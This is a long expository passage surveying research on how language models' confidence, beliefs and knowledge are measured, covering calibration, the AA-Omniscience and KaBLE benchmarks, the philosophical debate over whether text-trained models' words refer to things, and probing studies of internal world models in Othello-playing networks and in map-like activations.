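Users of commercial models usually can't examine activations, but they can ask a model how confident it is. Researchers judge these stated confidence levels by their calibration, or how closely they match the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and another 100 with 60%. If 70 of the first hundred and 55 of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points. The average gap, 12.5 points, is the expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration.

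A perfectly calibrated model can still give right and wrong answers the same confidence. Widely repeated errors, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, are especially hard to detect from the model's confidence. If most of its training text repeats the claim, little in that text would lower the model's confidence in it.

A related method shows a model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true". Luo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.58, close to chance, while ordinary probes on the same models' activations scored between 0.70 and 0.89. The activations therefore held information that the models did not use when judging their own answers. Both were small base models, and post-training can greatly improve how a model answers questions about a statement, as Laubrock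 found with negation.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model with no information about someone's birthday will probably give different dates. If it picked dates at random, five answers would all match about once in 18 billion attempts. But suppose 90% of the texts about a topic contain the same mistake, and the model gives the mistaken answer 90% of the time. Five independent answers would then all repeat the mistake 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

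Cheang and colleagues tried this with 200 prompts from each category, asking for five answers to each. Agreement separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of about 0.84 in both models, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.62. Repeating a question can reveal that a model has no settled answer, but the answers all come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence about the world. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about someone who buys several copies of the morning newspaper to make sure that what it says is true.

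### How well a belief survives among other beliefs

Repeating a question also doesn't test whether the answer fits with the model's other beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If the model also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

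Their measure adapts an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should remain probable when one supposes any other claim that one doesn't reject. For a believed statement P, let X be all the other statements in the test that the model does not disbelieve. The stability of P is

γ(P) = the share of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. If X contains 1,000 statements and P stays above the threshold for 880 of them, γ(P) is 0.88.

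Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. To train it to recognise the "neither" group, they included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They treated "true" as belief and "neither" as suspended judgment, so X contains both. For each pair of statements, they then gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied a similar probe.

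Across 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the definitions of words. A model's confidence in a statement predicted less than half of the variation in the statement's stability, and larger models were not consistently more stable. The same statements also tended to be unusually unstable in different models. That suggests a real pattern, although some of the similarity could come from using the same statements and the same kind of probe in every measurement.

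Dies and colleagues tested whether stability affected behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar confidence but different stability. They asked each model whether the statements were true and then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, the model's confidence changed more on average for the less stable beliefs. But the differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The measure counted increases in confidence as well as decreases, so a high value doesn't mean that the model gave up its answer.

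The formula gives every statement in X equal weight, although most have no bearing on P. Learning that Surat is in India, for example, should not affect anyone's view of Oslo. A low score may therefore partly reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the model or the probe. A high score does not indicate that a belief is true, either. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be extremely stable. The false oven temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted came close to this, surviving arguments and long reasoning.

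### How often recent models guess

A model can recognise that it lacks an answer and still guess, partly because of the training and scoring incentives that Kalai and colleagues described. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of both tendencies, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

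Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, published the first results in November 2025. Even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy until then. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 72.6% instead of declining or answering in part. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, answered 65.4% correctly and gave a wrong answer to 63.6% of the rest.

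These percentages imply that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 to 22.0%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more correct answers but also 1.8 more wrong ones, so both models had a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 43. Fable 5.1 had learned slightly more, but it was no better at deciding when to answer.

The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time. But when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or partly answered.

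Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%, so current models can abstain from nearly all the questions they would otherwise get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next with 8%. A low rate alone does not show good judgment, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The model must also answer a large share of the questions correctly.

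The rise in the best net score over the year shows great progress in what models can recall and in the balance between right and wrong answers, but the test doesn't sort errors by cause. Some of Fable 5.2's remaining 12% of errors may be answers with no basis in its training data, which a better signal of recall could help it withhold. Others may be strong false associations, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that such a signal would help less with those.

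### The words "know" and "believe"

Models must also distinguish what people say they know from what they say they believe. If someone says "I believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis", the sentence can be a true report of a belief even though the belief is false. The same sentence with "I know" would be false, because nobody can know something false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models understand such sentences, using a benchmark called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation).

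They collected 500 true statements from reference works, 50 in each of ten subjects, and changed each one slightly to make a false version. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" became "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994". They put all 1,000 statements into 13 question templates, which produced 13,000 questions. The templates included the following, where p stands for the statement.

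- "Is it true that p?" The right answer depends on p.
- "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes.
- "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" The answer is again always yes.
- "I know that p. Is it true that p?" The answer is yes if p is true. If p is false, the speaker has made a mistake about their own knowledge, and Suzgun and colleagues did not fix a right answer.

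The first version of the study covered 15 models. On average they confirmed a speaker's true beliefs 92.1% of the time but false beliefs only 54.4%. When the false belief belonged to James or Mary instead of the speaker, accuracy was 80.7%. In November 2025 Suzgun and colleagues published an expanded version with 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for the speaker's true beliefs and 64.4% for false ones. Immediately after a user said they believed the claim about knuckles, it sometimes answered that it could not determine whether they believed it.

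These questions test whether a model acknowledges what a speaker believes, not whether it can verify a claim. A program that always answered yes to "Do I believe that p?" would get full marks on that task without knowing anything about QR codes. A model that fails may know that QR codes come from Japan but answer based on its own view of the claim instead of the speaker's. GPT-4o had similar trouble with a user who believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was true but too recent for the model to have learned.

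Other KaBLE questions concern the truth of a claim. Models were more accurate in tasks with a phrase such as "I know" (92.1%) than in those without one (85.7%). People are usually right when they say they know something, so the phrase is weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't a measurement or a proof. The models also struggled with sentences such as "James knows that Mary knows that p". This implies that p is true, but many models did not consistently draw that conclusion.

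*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) challenged the idea that models cannot recognise a speaker's belief. Nguyen and Salim tested ten newer open models on the KaBLE statements, both with "believe" and with 17 other expressions in its place. The gap between accuracy on true and false claims varied greatly.

| Expression | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims |
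|---|---|
| I vaguely remember that | +50 points |
| I am certain that | +49 points |
| I believe that | +28 points |
| I seriously doubt that | −14 points |

Users' stated confidence affected the models' accuracy only at the top of the scale. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims barely changed.

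Nguyen and Salim argue that when asked whether the user believes a claim, the models instead answer whether it is true. This would explain the reversal for "seriously doubt", since a model that treats a claim as false will readily agree that someone doubts it. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In about 43% of a sample of responses, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these responses were correct only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

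That comparison alone could mislead, because difficult claims might cause both more checking and more errors. So Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, and average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". When they told the models to check facts, it fell to 37.2%. The models therefore largely had the ability, although nearly a fifth of their answers about false claims were still wrong when they were told not to check facts.

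They also tried to reduce the confusion inside the network by weakening attention to the claim while the model produced its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at identifying the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%, so the change had not just made it answer yes to everything. In the other nine models, the effect was small, mixed or absent.

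The reply changes the meaning of the original scores more than it contradicts them. In KaBLE, a model that strongly tends to correct falsehoods can score lower than one that repeats whatever the user says. The "fact-checking" in these experiments also only compared the claim with what the model had already learned, so it would have passed a widely repeated error and could have failed a true claim about a recent event, such as the Nobel Prize. Still, it would be unwise to tell every model to stop checking. A doctor recording a patient's beliefs needs them written down accurately, but a patient who asks about the same belief may need the correction.

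## Whether the words of a text-trained model refer to things

When researchers mark a model's sentence "water boils at 50°C at sea level" as false, they assume that the word "water" refers to water, as it would if a person had written the sentence. But a model trained only on text has never encountered the liquid, and philosophers disagree about whether its words and internal states refer to anything outside language.

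### The dictionary and the room

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, asking how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, apart from the meanings people read into them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each string of characters leads only to other strings. A person who already speaks another language might still work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. A learner with no first language has no such help, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer was in that position.

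Harnad's problem is closely related to John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding, so a computer cannot understand Chinese just by running a program. The question about "water" concerns reference rather than understanding, and a word might refer to something even if its user understands very little.

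Language models work with vectors instead of the explicit symbols Harnad had in mind. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that vectors raise a version of the same problem. If training sets the vector for "dog" only by how the word occurs among other words, it isn't obvious what would make the vector about dogs.

### The octopus argument

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a case against language models that can be applied to whether the models' words refer to things. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

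1. The octopus has access only to the signals and the patterns among them.
2. Meaning depends on a link between signals and something outside them, such as what a speaker intends to communicate or the thing the speaker is talking about.
3. Nobody can work out that link from the patterns alone.
4. A sender's signals have a meaning of their own only if the sender has worked out the link.

The conclusion is that the octopus's messages have only the meaning that the two people give them when they read them. The same is true of the outputs of a model trained only on text, because it is in the same position as the octopus.

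Critics attack different premises. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 2 because they think meaning can come from relations between a system's internal states. Gubelmann also objects to the theory of meaning behind the argument in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024). Coelho Mollo and Millière reject premise 3 because they think patterns in text reflect the world its writers live in. Mandelkern and Linzen give reasons to reject premise 4 in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), since people routinely refer to things without knowing what connects the word to the thing.

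Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail at unfamiliar practical questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Current models usually give plausible answers to such questions. This counts against the prediction but not against the argument, whose conclusion is about meaning rather than the quality of answers.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

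| Kind | What the word "dog", or the state behind it, connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds or movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, so that both mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | A store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs |

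"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects words to things in the world, solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem. On this view, linking words to each other only leads to more words, and linking them to a database only adds more symbols. Communication isn't enough either, because two speakers can coordinate what they mean by "dog" only if their words already mean something.

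Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, looks more promising. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a stored image of a dog is another internal state, so something still has to explain why it is an image of a dog. They imagine a device that records everything people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict what comes next in the recordings. The network would link "dog" to barking, fur and the movement of throwing a stick, but like a language model, it would only have learned to continue data that people had produced. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the only relevant kind of grounding but concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

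### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their solution on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what the state is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories try to explain how a mental state can be about something, usually using physical facts alone. On this approach, a system's state refers to a thing if the state meets two conditions.

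1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system.

Tree rings meet only the first condition. They carry information about a tree's age, but that isn't why trees have them. Activity in a frog's brain can meet both conditions. If a certain kind of activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, the same activity in a frog today has the function of carrying that information.

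The second condition also explains how a state can be wrong. When a frog snaps at a small pellet, the activity occurs without a fly. It still represents a fly, because that is what it is for, so it misrepresents the pellet. A theory based on correlation alone would have trouble explaining why the activity doesn't represent "fly or pellet".

### Applying the conditions to "dog"

Suppose a pattern of activations, D, appears when a model processes text about dogs and affects what the model writes next. Whether D refers to dogs may depend on how far training has progressed.

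After pretraining, D plausibly meets the first condition. As with water, a chain of causes runs from dogs to the model through the people who write about them. If dogs laid eggs, people would have written about it, and D would have turned out differently. The chain is indirect, but so is the one between enriched uranium and most people, who have only heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge one substantial difference: a text-trained model depends on other people for all its connections to the world.

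The second condition is harder to meet. D carries information about both dogs and how people use the word "dog", and pretraining rewards only the prediction of text. Many people believe that dogs see in black and white, though dogs can distinguish blue from yellow, and pretraining would favour the myth if most texts repeated it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this as a separate challenge from the lack of perception, because a model might fail to represent the world simply because its developers trained it to do something else.

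Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively reply that training could preserve a state in the network because that state tracks what the text is about. Writers can describe any situation in a vast number of ways, so a network needs less memory to track the situation than to memorise all the wordings. For example, a story about a dog that buries a bone might later mention "the puppy", "Rex" or "the hole in the lawn", and a state that tracks the dog and the bone helps predict all of these. They think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as the board games on which researchers have trained small models. Their argument does not settle the matter for D.

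Post-training for accuracy gives them a stronger argument. Suppose developers ask the model what colours dogs can see and reward it for mentioning blue and yellow. Training then strengthens the states that helped produce the answer, which is correct because of a fact about dogs' eyes. If enough of the training works this way, D acquires the function of carrying information about dogs, and so meets the second condition. A later mistake would then misrepresent dogs, whereas before it might only have been a poor prediction of text. D doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but the training has to reward accuracy about dogs, so rewarding correct answers about French cities would do little for D.

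### Whose judgment shapes the state

In practice the reward often comes from people, who may be wrong. A rater who believes the myth would reward "black and white". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concludes that pretrained states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly argues that models directly represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct, rather than the world. Reliance on human judgement seems to me the most serious difficulty for the argument from post-training, but it has less force when the reward depends on a measurement or on whether a program works.

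Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that fine-tuning contributes fairly little to what models can do, so it would be odd if it were what gave their words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and ability are separate, since simple animals have states that represent things, while a very capable system might have none.

Their account does have a strange consequence. If an untrained model started, by chance, with exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would give the same answers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would refer to nothing, because no training had selected them. Even a short period of further training could begin to change that.

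*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this result by basing a state's function on its present use instead of its history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever its developers trained it to do. Its internal parts get their functions from what they contribute to those answers, even if nobody knows how the parts work. Roman builders knew nothing of the minerals that made their concrete durable in seawater, but the minerals still served the builders' purpose. By this standard, D represents dogs if it helps the chatbot answer questions about dogs by carrying information about them. But D's meaning then depends partly on people's intentions, and Harnad had asked for meaning that belonged to the system itself.

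It is also easier to test whether a mechanism contributes to success now than whether training retained it for that reason. Quigley and Maynard (2026) separate these two questions in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*. Researchers can investigate the first by switching the mechanism off. In a simple simulated world and in a pilot study of word vectors, Quigley and Maynard found evidence of a present contribution, but they could not establish why training had retained the mechanism.

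### Whether images or a body would help

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to be grounded, since a text-trained model can already meet both conditions for grounding. They also argue that adding a camera or a body isn't enough to ground a model, though many people expect it to be. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with their captions, and it isn't clear that rewarding correct matches selected states for tracking anything in the world beyond what the matching required. Likewise, a robot's body doesn't help ground the language model that directs it unless training adjusts the model according to what the robot achieves.

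### Harnad's demand for direct contact

Harnad rejects this account. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he accepts that people learn most words through other words. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". But he argues that not every word can get its meaning this way, because a learner who knew none of the words in the description would learn nothing from it.

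Dictionaries show how much direct learning this requires. If a dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", a reader has to learn at least one of them in some other way. Every dictionary that defines all its own words contains such loops, and the reader has to already know at least one word from each. Harnad and his colleagues looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others from definitions alone, and found that about 1,000 words could be enough.

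For Harnad, learning those first words means learning to recognise and handle the things they name. A child learns which things are apples by trial and error, and finds out from the consequences when she is wrong. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people because they have already learned enough other words through touch, hearing and action. A text-trained model has no such words to start from. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad therefore requires a robot that can both act on things and talk about them as well as a person can. He also accepts that a model can teach a person new words without being grounded itself, because only the learner has to know what the words in the explanation refer to.

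The two sides are partly asking different questions. Harnad asks whether words mean anything to the model, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether its states are about things, which they think is possible without understanding. They also disagree about whether a system can refer to things if it relies entirely on other people's contact with them. The comparison with enriched uranium doesn't settle this, because people who have only read about uranium have handled many other things.

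### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare how people and models get from a question to a claim about the world. People can consult texts, but they also have experience of the world. Nothing in the model's process corresponds to that experience. The model processes text that people have already grounded, and a person then interprets its output.

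They describe three ways people ground their words. People perceive things, so a writer's idea of snow is causally connected to snow. People also act on things, and know what it is to grasp an object from having done it. Finally, people take responsibility for what they say, so someone who asserts that snow is white can be asked for reasons.

Floridi and colleagues also appeal to disquotation, the step from a sentence to what it describes. The sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. A person can take this step by claiming that snow is white and checking the claim against snow. On their account, a model only rearranges quoted material, and it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" but not that Paris is the capital of France.

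They accept that text reflects the structure of the world and that models can exploit this. They also consider Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that some internal states track things in the world, but reply that any such tracking depends on the work of the people who wrote the texts. Harnad agrees that models lack grounding, but he thinks "circumvent" is too generous and calls what the models do cheating.

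Comparing the routes can't decide by itself whether a model's words refer to things, because the comparison leaves experience out of the model's route from the start. The answer depends on whether reference borrowed from people is still reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is. If a model's internal state got its connection to dogs through people, they argue, that explains how the state refers to dogs and doesn't show that it fails to. Floridi and colleagues think a system has to establish some connection of its own.

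### The thermometer objection

Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote for a philosophy blog, objects to the whole approach. A thermometer's reading correlates with the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't understand temperature. Stegemann argues that longer causal chains and histories of selection only add correlation. In his view, meaning comes from the people who write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the results. If so, no list of causal conditions could be enough.

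Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, gives the harder example of an automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller so that its internal states guide it to the right result. These states seem to meet both conditions, yet few people would say the controller understands what heat is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept these examples because they don't claim that representing something requires understanding it. Cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding them. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers understanding from reference alone. Stegemann's broader claim, that causes can never explain meaning, is harder to assess because it applies to brains too. Kryszak asks how the electrical and chemical processes in a human brain acquire meaning.

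### Whether the problem arises at all

Gubelmann thinks that the problem doesn't apply to language models. He traces it to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language and so has to explain what gives those symbols their meaning. In his view, the problem would affect language models only if they relied on such an inner language, or if one adopted a theory of meaning on which words in a natural language such as English raise the same problem. He considers neither assumption reasonable.

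His title suggests that the norms governing how people use words are enough. Floridi and colleagues also appeal to norms but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think that only an agent who can be held responsible for a claim takes part in the practice. Appealing to norms therefore doesn't settle what a system must do to count as following them.

### Reference through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never had contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to him.

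They extend this to Izzy, a character who is profoundly isolated from the world but joins a speech community through writing. If Izzy writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he refers to Peano, although Kurt Gödel proved this. They think a language model's words can refer in the same way if the model belongs to the speech community. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald doubt that models belong to it, but argue that the models' words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

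*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that reference also requires intentions, which models lack. "Paris" can mean the capital of France, a city in Texas or a Trojan prince, and the speaker's intention normally determines which. A speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. Saul Kripke, whose work on names inspired much of this debate, also thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. The externalist case that models' words refer therefore depends on whether belonging to a community, or something else in how a model works, can replace that intention.

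Externalism applies most directly to words, while the two conditions of Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to internal states, so they could give different answers about the same model. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might divide up the world in ways unlike human concepts. The word "dog" in its output could then refer to dogs, because English speakers use it that way, even if the state behind the word tracked some other category.

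### Reference without truth

Under each of these theories, words can refer to something even in a false statement about it. A model whose words refer to Paris can still get its population, history or location wrong. Lucy's belief is false only because it is about Peano, and "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false only because "Paris" refers to Paris. If the model's words referred to nothing, that sentence would be false only as its readers interpret it. Likewise, the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F could be wrong about cakes only if it referred to them.

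Having support for a claim is different again. Floridi and colleagues define hallucination by a lack of support, whereas most researchers use the word for plausible false statements. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content, and let P_AI(h) be the set of claims that people would find in the model's answer. The answer is free of hallucination if

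P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

meaning that every claim in the answer also belongs to the first set. When a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna answered a question about writing Python code, its answer counted as a failure by this definition even if the code was correct, because nothing in the company's material supported it. The reverse can also happen. If the reference works that people rely on repeated the myth about dogs' eyesight, a model could refer to dogs, have support for saying that they see in black and white, and still be wrong.

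## Whether models recover the structure of the world behind the text

A sentence can refer to Paris and still wrongly place it in Italy. To avoid such mistakes without memorising every sentence about Paris, a network would need some internal record of how cities, countries and distances are related. Researchers use the term "world model" for internal structure that mirrors the workings of the system that produced the data and that the network uses to make predictions. They have looked for world models in networks trained on board games, ordinary text and planetary orbits, where they can check their findings against a known board, map or physical law.

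### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria that experimenters can test. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The living room is the world, in some state w. A camera turns it into an image α(w), the first part of the network turns the image into activations f₁(α(w)), and the rest of the network turns the activations into commands for the motors. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, can turn them into a simplified description of the room, φ(w), such as the robot's position on a floor plan:

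g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least approximately.

This condition is easy to meet by accident, so they add three others.

- The world model is learned if no equally simple function could get the floor plan directly from the camera image. Otherwise the input already contained it.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could get it from the network's output. A robot trained to report its position would obviously have to represent that position.
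- It is causal if changing the activations to indicate a different position changes the motor commands to match.

A world model can also be local, working for only some kinds of input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems. They don't count accuracy as evidence of a world model, because a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table. In their view, a network can also have a world model without simulating the results of actions.

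### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known evidence for a learned world model comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore records where discs were placed but not their current colours.

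Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists, generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. They treated each of the 60 playable squares as a word and trained the network only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or any information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. They also trained a network on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves. On games it could not have seen, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal, so it had not simply memorised the lists.

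They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time on the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that linear probes also work if they take into account whose turn it is. The network apparently tracks which discs belong to the player about to move rather than which are black.

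To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also used earlier activations and partly undid the change. If the network used its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

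After the intervention, the network's predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves. The intervention reduced that average to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never encountered anything like those boards, so it must have been applying something close to the rules.

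In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

The Othello network clearly meets the causal criterion. It also meets the learned one, because the colours on the board are not a simple function of the moves. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The move lists contain no illegal moves and determine the whole board, whereas text about the world contains errors and leaves most things out. A program also generated the 20 million games, and the network recovered that program's rules. It would have recovered different rules just as readily if the program had contained a bug.

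### Maps in the activations

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a world model in language models trained on ordinary text. They gave three Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested it on places it had not been trained on.

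They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. The scores were 0.79 and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, and much lower for places within New York City, at 0.22 and 0.36.

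Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well even if the model has no map of the world. If the activations only indicate which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude and assign them to every place there. It would put Marseille and Lille on the same spot in the middle of France and still get a high score. The geography would then be in the probe, which learned it from the correct coordinates, rather than in the model.

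To test whether the model had learned coordinates of its own, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others, but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned coordinates, and acknowledge that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as regions containing countries, could produce the same result.

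### Maps from word statistics

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a different doubt about these maps. Even a table of how often words occur together contains a rough linear map of the world, so the geography may already have been in the input, in which case the map would not count as learned.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the result such statistics can reproduce. Barenholtz used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for "Canary Islands" is the average of the vectors for "Canary" and "Islands", and no network processes the name. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which keep Paris in France separate from Paris in Texas. The table gives the results for about 6,000 places and 4,700 historical figures that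 the probes had not been trained on.

| What the probe was given | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error in location | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
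| Activations of Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors matched Pythia's R² on location and were statistically indistinguishable from Llama 2 on dates. They had an advantage because Barenholtz supplied the article each name referred to, which a language model has to infer. Still, the results show that fixed word associations are enough to produce most of the score.

To find the source of the associations, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of places in a particular direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to American universities such as Purdue and UCLA. Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". A probe can add up many such clues, even though none of these words contains a coordinate.

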